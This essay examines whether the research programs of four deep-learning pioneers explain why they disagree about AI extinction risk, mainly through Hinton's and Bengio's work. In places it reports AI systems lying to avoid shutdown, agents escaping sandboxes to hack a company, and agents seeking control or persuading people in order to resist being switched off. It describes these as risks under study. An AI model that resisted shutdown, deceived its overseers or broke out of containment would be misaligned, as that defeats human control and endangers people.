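# Do Their Research Programs Explain Why Hinton, Bengio, LeCun and Schmidhuber Disagree About AI Risk?

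## The four researchers and the question

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Jürgen Schmidhuber are computer scientists who helped found deep learning, the branch of artificial intelligence in which a program with many layers of adjustable numbers learns from examples. Nearly every prominent AI system of the 2020s uses it. Hinton and Bengio think that advanced AI poses an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control over the future. LeCun and Schmidhuber do not share their alarm.

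Their research may explain why they disagree. Each man has spent decades on a research program built around one idea of what intelligence is and how to make it. That idea could naturally have shaped what he expects of machines more capable than people, but showing that it did is harder than it looks.

### Who they are and where they stand

Hinton, who is British-Canadian, helped in the 1980s to make backpropagation the standard way to train a neural network. In 2012 he and two students built an image-recognition network that beat its rivals so clearly that much of the field changed methods. He left Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI's dangers and won the Nobel Prize in Physics the next year (IBTimes UK, *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'*, 2026). Kennedy (2026) published an interview with him on 20 November 2026 as *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns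 an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*. According to a fuller Bulgarian account of the interview, 24 Chasa's *Кръстникът на съвременния AI*, he called the chance that a superintelligent AI turns against humanity "significant".

Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, worked on how networks can represent words and sentences. His 2003 network for predicting the next word is an ancestor of today's chatbots. In 2025 he founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build trustworthy AI. It has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). On 24 November 2026, CBS News ran his position as a headline, *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

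LeCun developed convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns in every part of an image, and trained them at Bell Labs to read handwritten digits. He later became chief AI scientist at Meta and now chairs his own company, AMI Labs. In an interview that Fortune published on 1 October 2026, he said he was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity (Forlini, 2026, *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*).

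In 1997 Schmidhuber and his student Sepp Hochreiter published long short-term memory, a network that can hold on to information over many steps and that phones later used to recognise speech. He has directed the Dalle Molle Institute in Lugano since 1995 and also took a post at King Abdullah University of Science and Technology in Saudi Arabia, according to The Nomad Magazine's *Jürgen Schmidhuber*. The source for his position is older than those for the others. In a 2017 interview with BCG, the consulting firm, he expected superintelligent AIs to be interested mostly in one another and to have no more reason to kill people than people have to kill ants.

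All four backed neural networks when most of their colleagues did not. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun were also personally close. LeCun did postdoctoral work with Hinton in Toronto, Bengio and LeCun overlapped at Bell Labs, and the three shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Schmidhuber worked apart from them, in Munich and Lugano.

For years the three laureates presented a united front. In 2022 Hinton and LeCun were both still rebutting critics who thought deep learning had "hit a wall", as VentureBeat recalled in autumn 2023. That autumn the laureates began to argue about extinction in public posts, though LeCun also posted a photograph of the three of them with a reminder that people can disagree about important things and stay friends. Their research programs cannot by themselves explain a change of view, because nobody switched programs between 2022 and 2023. The claim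 must instead be that the programs led these men to interpret the same new evidence differently.

### The machines they are arguing about

A neural network is a large set of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. A digit reader like LeCun's takes in the brightness of every dot in a scanned image and produces ten scores, one for each digit. Training adjusts the weights until the right score tends to come out highest, without anyone writing a rule for what a 7 looks like.

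Backpropagation uses calculus to work out how to adjust each weight, starting from the output and moving backwards. Suppose an input of 1 passes through a first weight of 2 and then a second weight of 0.5, so the output is 1 × 2 × 0.5 = 1. If the correct answer is 2, the squared error is (2 − 1)² = 1. A tiny increase in the second weight reduces the error by about 4 times the increase. A tiny increase in the first reduces it by only about the size of the increase, because the first weight acts on the output through the second, which halves its effect. Increasing each weight by a tenth of its rate, to 2.1 and 0.9, raises the output to 1.89 and cuts the error to about 0.012. Large systems adjust billions of weights at once in this way, over enormous numbers of examples.

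A large language model, or LLM, is a neural network trained to predict the next piece of text. After "she put the kettle", it should give "on" a high probability. Developers usually train it further to follow instructions.

An agent is a system that chooses actions to reach a goal. An LLM becomes the core of an agent when software passes its output to other programs as commands and feeds the results back to it. If a user asks such a system to book a train ticket, it can search the timetable, pick a departure, fill in the form and check that the confirmation arrived.

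A world model is the part of a system that predicts what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. A child who pushes a cup towards the edge of a table expects it to fall. A robot with a good world model could compare the likely results of pushing and not pushing, and so avoid knocking the cup off. Researchers disagree about how far LLMs have adequate world models. LeCun left Meta to build world models because he regards LLMs as a dead end, according to *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026).

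An instrumental goal is something worth seeking because it helps with almost any other goal. The booking agent cannot finish if somebody switches it off halfway through, so staying on helps it make the booking even though nobody asked it to stay on. Hinton fears the extreme case, in which an AI "may derive subgoals that cause it to want to get rid of people", as Ma (2026) quotes him in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. Schmidhuber also thinks machines will have instrumental goals. Asked in Deutsche Telekom's *Video-Interview with Prof. Jürgen Schmidhuber, often described as the father of AI* what he would tell people who worry about robots that outdo them, he answered cheerfully that robots "certainly do need to secure their battery supply". Both men accept that machines with goals will need things, but they disagree about what follows from that.

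### Five questions inside one view

"Is he worried about AI?" runs several questions together. A person's risk view is easier to examine as his answers to five of them:

1. Will machines surpass people?
2. How soon?
3. Are present methods on the path there?
4. Can designers make the goals of such systems safe?
5. How bad would it be if machines displaced people?

Hinton and Schmidhuber both answer yes to the first question, and Schmidhuber's answer is more sweeping. In undated remarks collected by organism.earth, he expects AIs to spread through the solar system, the galaxy and eventually the visible universe, in a way that humans "won't be able to follow". He compares the change to the origin of life. This would mean human extinction only if the smarter machines ended up in control and losing control were fatal to people. Schmidhuber denies the second condition in his remark about ants.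 Hinton accepts both, saying in 24 Chasa's rendering that a system that saw people as an obstacle to its goals "could easily get rid of us".

People who agree that machines will surpass us can still disagree widely about the danger. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two people are each 95% sure that machines will surpass us. The first gives a 50% chance that the machines' goals then turn out unsafe, and a 40% chance that unsafe goals lead to extinction. Multiplying the three gives a 19% chance of extinction. The second person puts the chance of unsafe goals at 5% and the chance that they lead to extinction at 20%, which gives just under 1%, a twentieth of the first person's estimate.

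The fifth question calls for a value judgment, so it cannot be part of the multiplication. Two people could assign the same probability to machines displacing humanity, but one might consider it the worst thing that could happen and the other the next stage of evolution. Further evidence about neural networks would not settle that disagreement.

LeCun disagrees on different questions. In the 2023 exchange that VentureBeat reported, he addressed the second and third when he complained of technology leaders who believe that superhuman AI is "just around the corner" and will share all the characteristics of current LLMs. He was just as firm on the fourth in Seoul on 12 October 2026, when he argued that AI development under proper safety standards is safer than building jets, as Park (박, 2026) reported in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. Hinton's hope on the fourth question depends on people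 making the systems "so they really care about us". IBTimes UK correctly adds that nobody has a reliable method for doing so.

A single probability of doom leaves out all of this, and it may also depend on whether the person giving it has allowed for other people's views. Fortune gives Hinton's estimate as a 10% to 20% chance that AI wipes out humans once superintelligence exists. *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, a page from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, puts Hinton's "independent personal assessment" above 50%. Much of the gap probably arises because the lower figure allows for colleagues who disagree with him, while the higher one reflects only his own reasoning.

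### Four tests

If a research program explains a researcher's view of AI risk, four things should be true. None is decisive alone, and some are much stronger evidence than others.

The first test, ORDER, is whether the research program came before the view on risk. All four men pass in a broad sense, since they were building neural networks decades before any of them argued publicly about extinction in these terms. This makes it a weak test of the men, and it works better on particular ideas. For example, Bengio founded LawZero after he became alarmed, so his view led to the program and its research cannot have caused his alarm.

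The MECHANISM test is whether the person's own argument uses the program's ideas. LeCun's argument that LLMs are a dead end passes, because it comes directly from his work on world models. His response to the hack of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 fails. He blamed "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the sealed environments that were supposed to contain the agents, and told Forlini that many people in AI safety have an agenda to push. A security engineer with no theory of intelligence could say the same. The instrumental-goal argument raises the same difficulty for Hinton, because anyone who accepts that agents pursue goals can make it, whatever their view of brains.

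The third test, CHANGE, is the most informative. If a research program explains a researcher's view, the view should change when his beliefs within the program change, and mostly stay the same otherwise. Bengio seemed to pass this test in January 2026, when he told Fortune (2026) that his optimism had risen "by a big margin" because his latest research pointed to a technical solution to AI's biggest safety risks. Yet by September he was warning that humanity is "losing control" of the technology, with autonomous agents as the central threat. The two statements are compatible if his research changed his answer to the fourth question while the conduct of companies and governments kept him highly alarmed overall. In that case, his program could explain one of his five answers, and the rest would have other causes.

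Hinton may be an example of the opposite kind. HeadTopics' *Geoffrey Hinton Warns of AI Extinction Risk Within Three Years* reports that he expected machines to pass human intelligence in about a decade, until lectures by Paul Christiano, the founder of the Alignment Research Center, persuaded him that it might take eighteen months. HeadTopics is a news aggregator, so the report deserves caution. If it is right, the biggest recent shift in Hinton's timeline came from listening to somebody else and required no change in his own research program.

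The last test, TRANSFER, is whether others who share the program also share the view, as they should if the program explains it. The result depends on how broadly the program is defined. If it is deep learning as a whole, the explanation fails, because the three Turing laureates share deep learning but split two to one on AI risk. The program therefore has to be something narrower, such as Hinton's interest in how brains learn or LeCun's in world models. But a narrower program leaves fewer colleagues on whom to test the explanation, and a program with only one member passes TRANSFER automatically, without providing any evidence for the explanation.

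### What four cases cannot show

The sample is only four researchers, and each has a different research program. Any trait that differs for each of them will "fit" whatever views they hold. Their programs would fit equally well if LeCun were alarmed about AI risk and Hinton were calm.

Broader traits have the same problem. If two of the four researchers have a trait and two lack it, there are six possible pairs who could have it. Two of those six match the split between alarmed and calm exactly, so a trait with no bearing on AI has a one-in-three chance of matching it. Among five unrelated traits of this kind, the chance that at least one matches is about 87%, and among ten it is 98%. One trait that does match is where they worked, since Hinton and Bengio made their careers largely in Canada and LeCun and Schmidhuber did not. Nobody would attribute the dispute to Canada, but its correlation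 with the split is as strong as that of any feature of their research programs.

The choice of cases also matters, because these four are famous partly for disagreeing, and including other pioneers would change the count. At a keynote in August 2026, Hinton appeared with Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, and Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet database that researchers used to show that deep learning worked. Buntz (2026) reports in *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* that Ng and Li both acknowledged cybersecurity risks and objected to the extreme rhetoric. In Cerf (2026), *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning at Berkeley, calls "superintelligence" a science-fiction term. Adding Ng, Li and Jordan would turn an even split into two against five. In October, Hinton joined 400 scientists in calling for a global AI containment body, as Constantin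 (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*, and drawing on that group could just as easily tilt the count the other way. Finding out what the field thinks would take a survey with a defined population.

The four men's accounts of why they hold their views mostly date from after they formed those views, so hindsight may have shaped the accounts. In an open letter of October 2026, *‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) writes that he had long minimised his colleagues' warnings because he could not face the thought that his life's work might do harm. He calls this motivated reasoning and says he could not keep it up after ChatGPT arrived. This explanation attributes his earlier calm to attachment to his work, which almost any researcher might feel, and gives the content of that work no role. And if he misjudged his own reasons for twenty years, his present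 account of them could be mistaken too. The other three have made no similar admission, but their accounts could also be mistaken.

On their companion page, Yudkowsky and Soares treat explanations of the disagreement as an "afterthought" and recommend weighing the arguments directly. They take the split as a sign that the field is technically immature. Their advice is sound for deciding who is right, because a belief with an embarrassing origin can still be true. But most people cannot weigh the technical arguments and have to count experts instead, so it matters to them how the experts reached their views. Hinton's and Bengio's alarm counts as two pieces of evidence if they reached it separately, but as something closer to one if it came from a shared assumption or if one of them got it from the other. LeCun's and Schmidhuber's calm should be discounted in the same way if it has a common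 source.

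## Hinton: brain-inspired learning

For about fifty years, Geoffrey Hinton worked from the idea that because the brain learns by changing the strengths of the connections between its neurons, a machine that does something similar should be able to learn too. He also expected machines to improve as they became more like brains. He gave up that expectation in the spring of 2023, and around the same time he began warning the public about human extinction from AI. If anyone's research program can explain their view of AI risk, Hinton's probably can.

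### The search for the brain's learning rule

Hinton's interest in the brain began when a school friend told him that it might store memories the way a hologram stores an image. In WNYC Studios' *Geoffrey Hinton on How Neural Networks Revolutionized AI*, he explains that every part of a hologram holds the whole picture, so half a hologram still shows all of it, only fuzzier. The psychologist Karl Lashley had removed parts of rats' brains and found that the rats still remembered things, which is hard to explain if memory is like a filing cabinet with a separate file for each event, as people usually described it.

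As a student at Cambridge, Hinton heard the philosopher Bernard Williams make the related point that different thoughts must correspond to different physical arrangements inside a brain, whereas a computer's software does not depend on its hardware. Rothman (2023), in *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*, reports that the remark struck him. Half a century later, Hinton based his case for alarm about AI on the same contrast.

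When Hinton did his doctorate in Edinburgh in the 1970s, most AI researchers wrote knowledge into their programs as symbols and rules. He and his collaborators James McClelland and David Rumelhart thought the mind spreads each concept over many small features. "Chimpanzee" might be a pattern of activity across furriness, four-leggedness, being a primate and so on, and "gorilla" a slightly different pattern across the same features. Someone who learns that chimpanzees like onions strengthens connections from those features, and so also expects gorillas to like onions, without needing a rule about apes. The drawback is that no single connection holds the fact about onions, so nobody can extract it and give it to another network.

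A network of this kind needs a way to find good weights. With Terrence Sejnowski, Hinton designed one in 1983, the Boltzmann machine. Its units switch on and off partly at random, and the signals from neighbouring units make each switch more or less likely. Training alternates between two phases. In the waking phase the researchers fix some of the units to match a real example, such as a picture of a face. In the sleeping phase the network runs freely and produces patterns of its own. For each pair of connected units the rule is:

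change in weight = learning rate × (how often both are on when awake − how often both are on when asleep)

If two units are on together 80% of the time when awake and 50% when asleep, the difference is 0.3 and the connection grows stronger. If the figures are reversed, it weakens. Learning stops when the patterns the network produces asleep have the same statistics as the data it receives awake. Nobody has to give the network the right answers, and each connection needs information only from the two units it joins, which a real synapse could plausibly get. Hinton hoped that the brain learned like this. "If I was God, I'd make it true," he told Rothman. But as the machines grew, their built-in randomness tended to overwhelm them.

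Hinton, Rumelhart and Ronald Williams showed in 1986 how well backpropagation could train a network with several layers, and acknowledged in the same paper that it was not a plausible model of learning in brains. A brain cannot rewind its activity to find which connection caused a mistake. Hinton found the method intellectually unsatisfying, but said that "unfortunately, it just works better."

Hinton used backpropagation but kept looking for the learning rule the brain uses. In late 2022 he proposed the forward-forward algorithm, which drops the backward pass. The network makes one forward pass on real data, in which each layer learns to respond more strongly, and another on false data, in which each layer learns to respond less. The two passes resemble waking and sleeping, an idea he had begun working with almost forty years earlier.

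Hinton's faith in the brain as a guide had also led to methods that worked in practice. He gave two examples at an October 2023 panel transcribed by CBMM (2023), an MIT centre for research on brains and machines. Dropout, a training method that silences units at random, came partly from the observation that real neurons sometimes fail to fire. Researchers who studied vision told him that the smooth response curve then used in artificial units was a poor model of a neuron, and the simpler curve that replaced it worked better.

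### What he said about danger before 2023

For most of his career, Hinton thought that his field would succeed only after his death, if at all. When he saw *The Terminator* in the 1980s, he was pleased that its murderous computer was a neural network, because it meant somebody thought the technology had a future.

By 2015 deep learning was working, and Hinton, then at Google, gave the keynote at a Royal Society meeting in London. The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) describes his conversation there with Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* had popularised the idea of machines escaping human control. Hinton expected human-level AI "no sooner than 2070". He told Bostrom he was in "the camp that is hopeless", meaning that he thought political systems would use AI to terrorise people. When Bostrom asked why he did the research, Hinton said he could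 give the usual arguments, but the truth was that the prospect of discovery was "too sweet".

When the reporter asked whether people could control such an AI, Hinton compared the question to asking whether a child can control its parents. He said a baby can control its mother because biology has wired her to respond, but that less intelligent things otherwise don't have a good record of controlling more intelligent ones.

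Eight years before his public warnings, Hinton already believed that machines would reach human level and that people would probably fail to control them. He was calm because he thought the problem was decades away.

### Mortal computation

In his last years at Google, Hinton tried to build AI on hardware that was more like a brain. A digital computer stores each weight as a number, so an engineer can copy the numbers to another machine and get exactly the same behaviour. A brain holds its weights in its physical connections, and Hinton wanted chips that would do the same by adjusting conductances, which determine how easily current flows through each connection.

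Analog hardware appealed to Hinton because it could use far less energy. A voltage applied across a conductance produces a current equal to their product, and currents that meet on a wire add up. The circuit therefore does the multiplying and adding that an artificial neuron needs, using almost no energy. A digital chip has to fetch every number from memory and switch many transistors to get the same result. Hinton told Rothman that switching to analog hardware could cut the power needed from a megawatt to thirty watts, a reduction of more than thirty thousand times.

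But no two analog chips are exactly alike. A network would learn to rely on the quirks of its own chip, and its weights would be useless on any other. When the chip failed, the network's knowledge would be lost, so Hinton called the approach mortal computation.

Mortal hardware also makes backpropagation unreliable, because the method requires an accurate model of how each connection behaves to calculate how much earlier connections contributed to an error. Suppose the calculation uses a weight of 0.5 for a connection that physically behaves like 0.3. It then overstates the preceding weight's contribution to the error by two-thirds, and such mistakes compound in a network with many layers. In the abstract of his lecture *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?*, Hinton says that analog machines need a learning procedure that works without a good model of their own hardware.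 Nobody has found one that scales as well as backpropagation.

Mortal machines could still pass knowledge to one another through distillation, a method Hinton had devised for compressing a large network into one small enough to run on a phone. The student network learns to imitate the teacher network's outputs, including its degrees of confidence. Hinton's example is an art teacher who says that a painting is a Titian, but a peculiar one that looks quite like a Raphael. The label "Titian" alone, chosen from a thousand painters, conveys at most about ten bits of information, while a probability for each painter can convey much more. Even so, Hinton calls this kind of education "a slow and painful process".

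### The reversal

Hinton gave his fullest technical account of his change of mind on the CBMM panel, about half a year after it happened. The moderator asked what neuroscience and AI could still offer each other, and Hinton answered with a short history of his beliefs.

Hinton had been thinking that spring about analog computation and ways to save energy. Weighing the benefits of mortal machines meant considering what they would give up, including the ability to run many copies of the same model that behave identically. He then began to think that digital networks, with their copies and backpropagation, might be better than brains. They were still somewhat smaller, he said, but they held far more knowledge in far fewer weights. He came to believe they were "probably just a better form of intelligence". Evolution could not have produced them because they use too much energy, so people had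 to build them.

Hinton therefore doubted an assumption behind his own research. He said that for fifty years he had thought making an AI a bit more like the brain would make it work a bit better, but "I no longer really believe that". He thought AI researchers might already have taken most of the inspiration they could from neuroscience. Near the end of the session, he added that he had always assumed the brain used some form of backpropagation, but now suspected that it did "something dumber".

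This change of belief gives Hinton reason to expect the danger much sooner. When he thought the brain had the better design, he could expect machines to lag behind people until somebody worked out how brains learn, a problem he had found hard throughout his career. If digital networks already have the better design, engineers don't need to solve that problem first and can keep making existing systems larger and giving them more data. That leaves little support for a date of 2070, which made sense under his old belief.

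In this account, Hinton described a change in his estimate of what machines can do. He did not mention extinction or loss of control, and he argues separately that AI is dangerous.

### How much better is digital?

Hinton argues that digital intelligence is superior because digital networks can share what they learn far faster than people can, and because backpropagation may be a better learning procedure than whatever the brain uses.

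Identical copies of a network can share what they learn by averaging their weight changes. For example, if a particular weight is 0.50 in two copies, training on medical papers might call for raising it by 0.04 in one, while training on legal cases might call for lowering it by 0.02 in the other. The average change is an increase of 0.01, so both copies move to 0.51, and each benefits a little from the other's training. Real systems do this for every weight at once. The method works only because the copies are identical. In two networks that trained separately, the unit that detects curves in one may be in the same position as a unit that detects straight edges in the other, and averaging their weights usually ruins both. The problem is worse for two brains, because even their connections don't match.

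In an interview excerpted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on digital AI advantage*, Hinton says that copies of a model with a trillion connections exchange on the order of a trillion bits. He puts the figure for people at about 100 bits a sentence, according to someone's notes on one of his lectures, *Hinton: language as a modelling medium and mortal computation*. One exchange between copies therefore moves about as many bits as ten billion sentences, which would take a person about 950 years to say at one sentence every three seconds without stopping.

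The comparison exaggerates what the copies learn, however. A copy calculates its proposed changes from weights that the other copies already have and data it has just read, so those changes cannot contain more new information than the data did. A copy that has read a thousand sentences, at 100 bits each, has at most 100,000 bits of new information to share, even if it adjusts a trillion weights. It would have to read ten billion sentences between exchanges before all trillion bits could be new. Images and video contain more information than text, so they raise the limit but do not remove it. Sharing mainly saves time, because each copy gains from text that it never had to read.

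Ten thousand copies are also less like ten thousand scholars than Hinton's descriptions suggest. If the copies average their changes after every step, the result is the same as if one network had read all the data for that step and then made a single change. More copies make that change more accurate, but with diminishing returns. Going from 100 copies to 10,000 cuts the random error only by a factor of ten. Once the error is small, extra copies hardly help, because the network still has to take many steps one after another. Copies that go longer without averaging can learn more independently, but they drift apart, and eventually their weights no longer combine well. Most deployed chatbots do not update their weights after each conversation, so this sharing takes place only during training.

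Hinton could fairly reply that even a single reader is alarming if it reads fast enough. A person who read 250 words a minute, twelve hours a day, for seventy years would get through about 4.6 billion words. Reading ten trillion words, roughly the amount used to train a recent large model, would take more than two thousand such lifetimes. This is consistent with Hinton's claim that chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person. The advantage is real, although a trillion bits is a poor measure of it.

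His evidence for the superiority of backpropagation is weaker. Digital Scholarship quotes Hinton telling the television journalist Scott Pelley that the biggest chatbots have about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbots know far more. He takes this to suggest that chatbots have a much better way of getting knowledge into their connections.

But the chatbot has also had far more text to learn from. By the figures above, it gets about ten words of training for every connection, while a person who lives for seventy years has around 45,000 connections for every second of life. The chatbot has to compress a lot of data into relatively few connections, and a procedure that does this well could be bad at the person's task, which is to learn as much as possible from each experience. On the CBMM panel, Hinton himself conceded that chatbots might know more per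 connection simply because they have had more experience.

Hinton answered the usual complaint that networks need far more examples than people do by saying that researchers had been comparing an MIT undergraduate with a network that knew nothing. If the undergraduate and a trained large language model both learn a new task from a few examples, the gap mostly closes. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that networks can never learn quickly. It does not show that backpropagation beats the brain's method, since the model had already trained on thousands of lifetimes' worth of text. Hinton has a strong case that digital systems can accumulate more knowledge than any person, but only a suggestive one that they learn better from the same experience.

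### From capability to danger

Hinton recognises that a machine could know more than anyone without wanting anything. He writes in his abstract that digital intelligences did not evolve and should therefore be less susceptible to religion and wars, so his comparison with biology is reassuring about their motives. His warning is conditional: if a digital superintelligence ever wanted to take control, people would be unlikely to stop it.

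Hinton uses instrumental goals to explain why an AI system might seek control. He told Rothman that a very general one is to "get more control", and that nobody knows how to stop machines from ever pursuing it. A system that is good enough with words could persuade people to act for it, so it would not need weapons or a robot body. Hinton compared this to Donald Trump, who in his view could invade the Capitol with words alone.

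The argument is sound, but it does not show how strongly real systems would pursue control. Control can help an agent reach a goal and still have drawbacks that outweigh the benefit. If training penalises a booking agent whenever it resists being switched off, the agent may do best by letting people switch it off, even if that leaves a booking unfinished. But developers who reward agents for completing long, difficult tasks also reward them for getting round obstacles, which can include a human with an off switch. Which tendency is stronger depends on the training and has to be tested. According to the lecture notes, Hinton claimed that language models already lie to avoid being shut down. Such behaviour shows that the danger is possible, but a few examples cannot show how common the behaviour is or whether better training would remove it.

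Digital copying does make it harder to recover from a mistake. Destroying a computer achieves little if somebody has saved the weights, because another machine can run them. Hinton cites this immortality as a reason to fear a digital takeover. But copying also helps people stay in control, because they can freeze a system, run the same copy through thousands of tests and go back to an earlier version if a new one behaves badly. Mortal machines would allow almost none of this, since nobody could duplicate or restore them.

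### Did chatbots change his mind?

A Noema essay written the week after Hinton's February 2024 lecture at Oxford gives a simpler explanation that leaves out analog chips. It attributes his epiphany to the March 2023 release of GPT-4, OpenAI's language model, and says that it led him to leave Google and express regret over much of his life's work. Rothman also reports that Hinton grew more uneasy the more he used ChatGPT. Hinton had replied to a request from Fox News with one line, calling Fox News an "oxy moron". For fun, he asked ChatGPT to explain the joke. It first missed the significance of the space. Hinton was astonished when, after he pointed this out, it answered that the name implied Fox News was addictive, like the drug OxyContin.

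The essay is not reliable in every detail. Hinton told Rothman that he did not regret his work, and once answered a journalist's question about this with a link to Édith Piaf's "Non, je ne regrette rien". The essay's central claim is still plausible, and it can't be refuted from the dates, because GPT-4 came out in the same spring as the epiphany.

Hinton's own account depends on the chatbots. He could not have concluded that digital networks hold more knowledge in fewer connections than brains do without a network that held a great deal of knowledge. By 2023, engineers at Google and elsewhere had been sharing weights across machines to train networks for about a decade, but the resulting networks now performed much better.

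The chatbots alone do not explain his conclusion either. Millions of people used GPT-4 and were impressed, but very few of them decided that digital intelligence was a better form than biological intelligence. Hinton was already comparing the two forms for his work when he saw the evidence, and it contradicted a belief he had held for fifty years. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, said on the CBMM panel that he had realized four or five years earlier that AI was moving away from the brain, because models kept improving predictably as they grew. So the models' performance was enough to persuade an expert that AI no longer needed to follow the brain. Hinton's work on mortal computation probably explains why he considered the copying of weights so important, and why the conclusion troubled him so much.

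His later versions of the story have become simpler. In an interview quoted in CEOInterviews' *Geoffrey Hinton on AI architecture*, he says he "suddenly realized" that digital systems had something much better than our brains, then immediately describes copies that average their weights. That passage omits the jokes and the months of growing unease. People often simplify a story they have told many times, so the October 2023 panel is the better guide to the technical change in his thinking, and Rothman's profile is the better guide to the slower, more emotional one.

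### Since the reversal

Hinton has kept to the capability argument. He gave a lecture called "Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence?" at Oxford in 2024 (University of Oxford, *Romanes Lecture*, 2024) and another with the same title in June 2025 (University of Bristol, *Richard Gregory Memorial Lecture*). His ideas about how to respond to AI risk have changed more.

In 2015 Hinton named one exception to the rule that the less intelligent do not control the more intelligent, which was a baby controlling its mother. In August 2025, at the Ai4 conference in Las Vegas, he drew on that exception to propose that developers give AI systems something like maternal instincts, so that the systems will still care about people after they become much more intelligent than us.

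With this proposal, Hinton returns to biology as a guide to making machines safe, two years after he stopped relying on it to make them capable. But evolution built a mother's concern for her child over millions of years, and Hinton himself stresses that digital intelligences did not evolve. Developers would have to produce the concern by training and then check that it was genuine, which is the unsolved problem the proposal was supposed to address. Even if they succeeded, it is not clear that people would be in charge. A baby controls its mother only in the sense that she responds to its needs, and she makes the decisions. If existential risk includes permanently losing human control over the future, a world in which kind machines act as permanent parents might be one of the outcomes to avoid, even if everyone in it were comfortable.

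He has also become readier to call for restraint. In 2023 he declined to sign a petition for a six-month pause in AI research, saying that China would not stop for six months. He told Rothman at the time that the United Nations might be able to stop AI if the UN really worked. The global containment body he supported in October 2026 is closer to that idea than to the petition, because it would aim to bind every country.

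### Order, mechanism and change

Hinton's view of what machines can do passes the test of ORDER. He knew about the separation of software from hardware as a student and worked on analog chips in his last years at Google, before he concluded in 2023 that digital intelligence was superior and close. That conclusion cannot have caused his pessimism about control, because he expressed the pessimism in 2015, when he still believed that AI should imitate the brain.

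MECHANISM gives a similar result. It is hard to imagine Hinton's capability argument without his research, because it relies on weights, copies, distillation and backpropagation. His argument about control uses none of these, and Bostrom, a philosopher rather than a neural network researcher, had already made it. Hinton may have reached the same conclusion independently, since it takes only a few steps. Still, in a count of expert opinion, his view should count more as independent evidence about how capable machines will become than about whether they will try to take over.

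The evidence from CHANGE is the best in Hinton's case. In 2023 he abandoned the central belief of his program, and he also changed his answers about how soon machines would surpass people and by which methods. He stayed gloomy about control, but that answer had never depended on the program. We would expect this pattern if the program explains part of his view. The inference is weaker because the chatbots could have changed his technical belief and his timeline separately. Paul Christiano's lectures also weaken it, because they reportedly affected Hinton's timeline and were not part of his own research.

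## Bengio: representation learning and deliberate reasoning

Yoshua Bengio began warning publicly about AI risk in the same months as Hinton, but without giving up any long-held belief about intelligence. He had argued for years that neural networks were good at fast intuition and bad at deliberate reasoning, and in 2023 he still thought so. He had, however, changed his estimate of how much else was missing. He had been building tools to address the weakness in reasoning, and he has since based a proposal for safe AI on them. His research could therefore have shaped both how soon he expects the danger and whether he thinks anyone can avert it.

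### Finding the causes behind the data

A digital photograph of a face is a grid of numbers that depend on whose face it is, which way the head points and where the light comes from. Moving the lamp changes nearly every number, even though only one of these factors has changed. In their 2013 review *Representation Learning*, Bengio, Aaron Courville and Pascal Vincent argued that a learning program's success depends heavily on whether its internal description of the data separates such hidden factors.

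Separating the factors lets a program learn from fewer examples, because the factors multiply. A hundred people, twenty head positions and ten kinds of lighting make 20,000 combinations. A program that treats each combination as a new case needs examples of them all. One that has separated the factors has only 130 things to learn, and it can recognise a familiar face in lighting it has never seen on that person. Bengio's 2003 language model reduced what it had to learn in the same way. It gave every word a list of learned features, so what it learned about "cat" partly carried over to "dog".

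In *The Consciousness Prior* (2017), Bengio added an assumption about how the factors relate to one another. A prior is what a learner assumes before it sees any data. "Consciousness" refers to a neuroscience theory that treats consciousness as a bottleneck, where attention picks a few items from everything the brain is processing and broadcasts them to the rest of the brain. For example, the thought "If I drop this glass, it will break" mentions only two or three of the thousands of things a person knows about, yet it is very likely to be true. Bengio proposed building networks on the assumption that short statements like this can describe much of the world.

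If the assumption is right, a system has far less to learn. Twenty yes-or-no facts about a kitchen can combine in 2²⁰ ways, so a full table of their probabilities has 1,048,576 entries. If twenty rules govern the kitchen and each links three facts, each rule needs 2³ = 8 entries, and the whole description needs 160. The system can also chain short rules to reach conclusions about kitchens it has never encountered.

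In December 2019 Bengio gave a keynote at NeurIPS, the field's main conference, and described this agenda using terms the psychologist Daniel Kahneman had made famous. System 1 is fast, intuitive thinking, such as driving a familiar route while chatting. System 2 is slow, deliberate thinking, such as working out where to turn in an unfamiliar city. Bengio thought deep learning had mastered system 1 and needed system 2 to cope with situations unlike its training data. In *Inductive Biases for Deep Learning of Higher-Level Cognition* (2020), Anirudh Goyal and Bengio listed assumptions to build into such a network. Its variables should include causes, its knowledge should sit in reusable modules, and a change in the world should usually alter only a few mechanisms.

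### Keeping several explanations alive

Careful reasoning also means considering more than one explanation, but many training methods push a network towards a single best answer. In 2021 Emmanuel Bengio, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues introduced GFlowNets, which sample many good answers instead. Their first use was in chemistry, where a program can score molecules for how well they are likely to bind to a protein. The scores are rough and the top molecule may fail in the laboratory, so chemists want a varied list of good candidates.

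A GFlowNet aims to produce each candidate x with a probability proportional to its reward R(x):

P(x) ∝ R(x), which means P(x) = R(x) ÷ (the sum of all the rewards)

Suppose three molecules have rewards of 6, 3 and 1. The rewards add up to 10, so the network should produce the molecules 60%, 30% and 10% of the time. A method that maximises reward would pick the first molecule every time, so the chemists would never see the other two.

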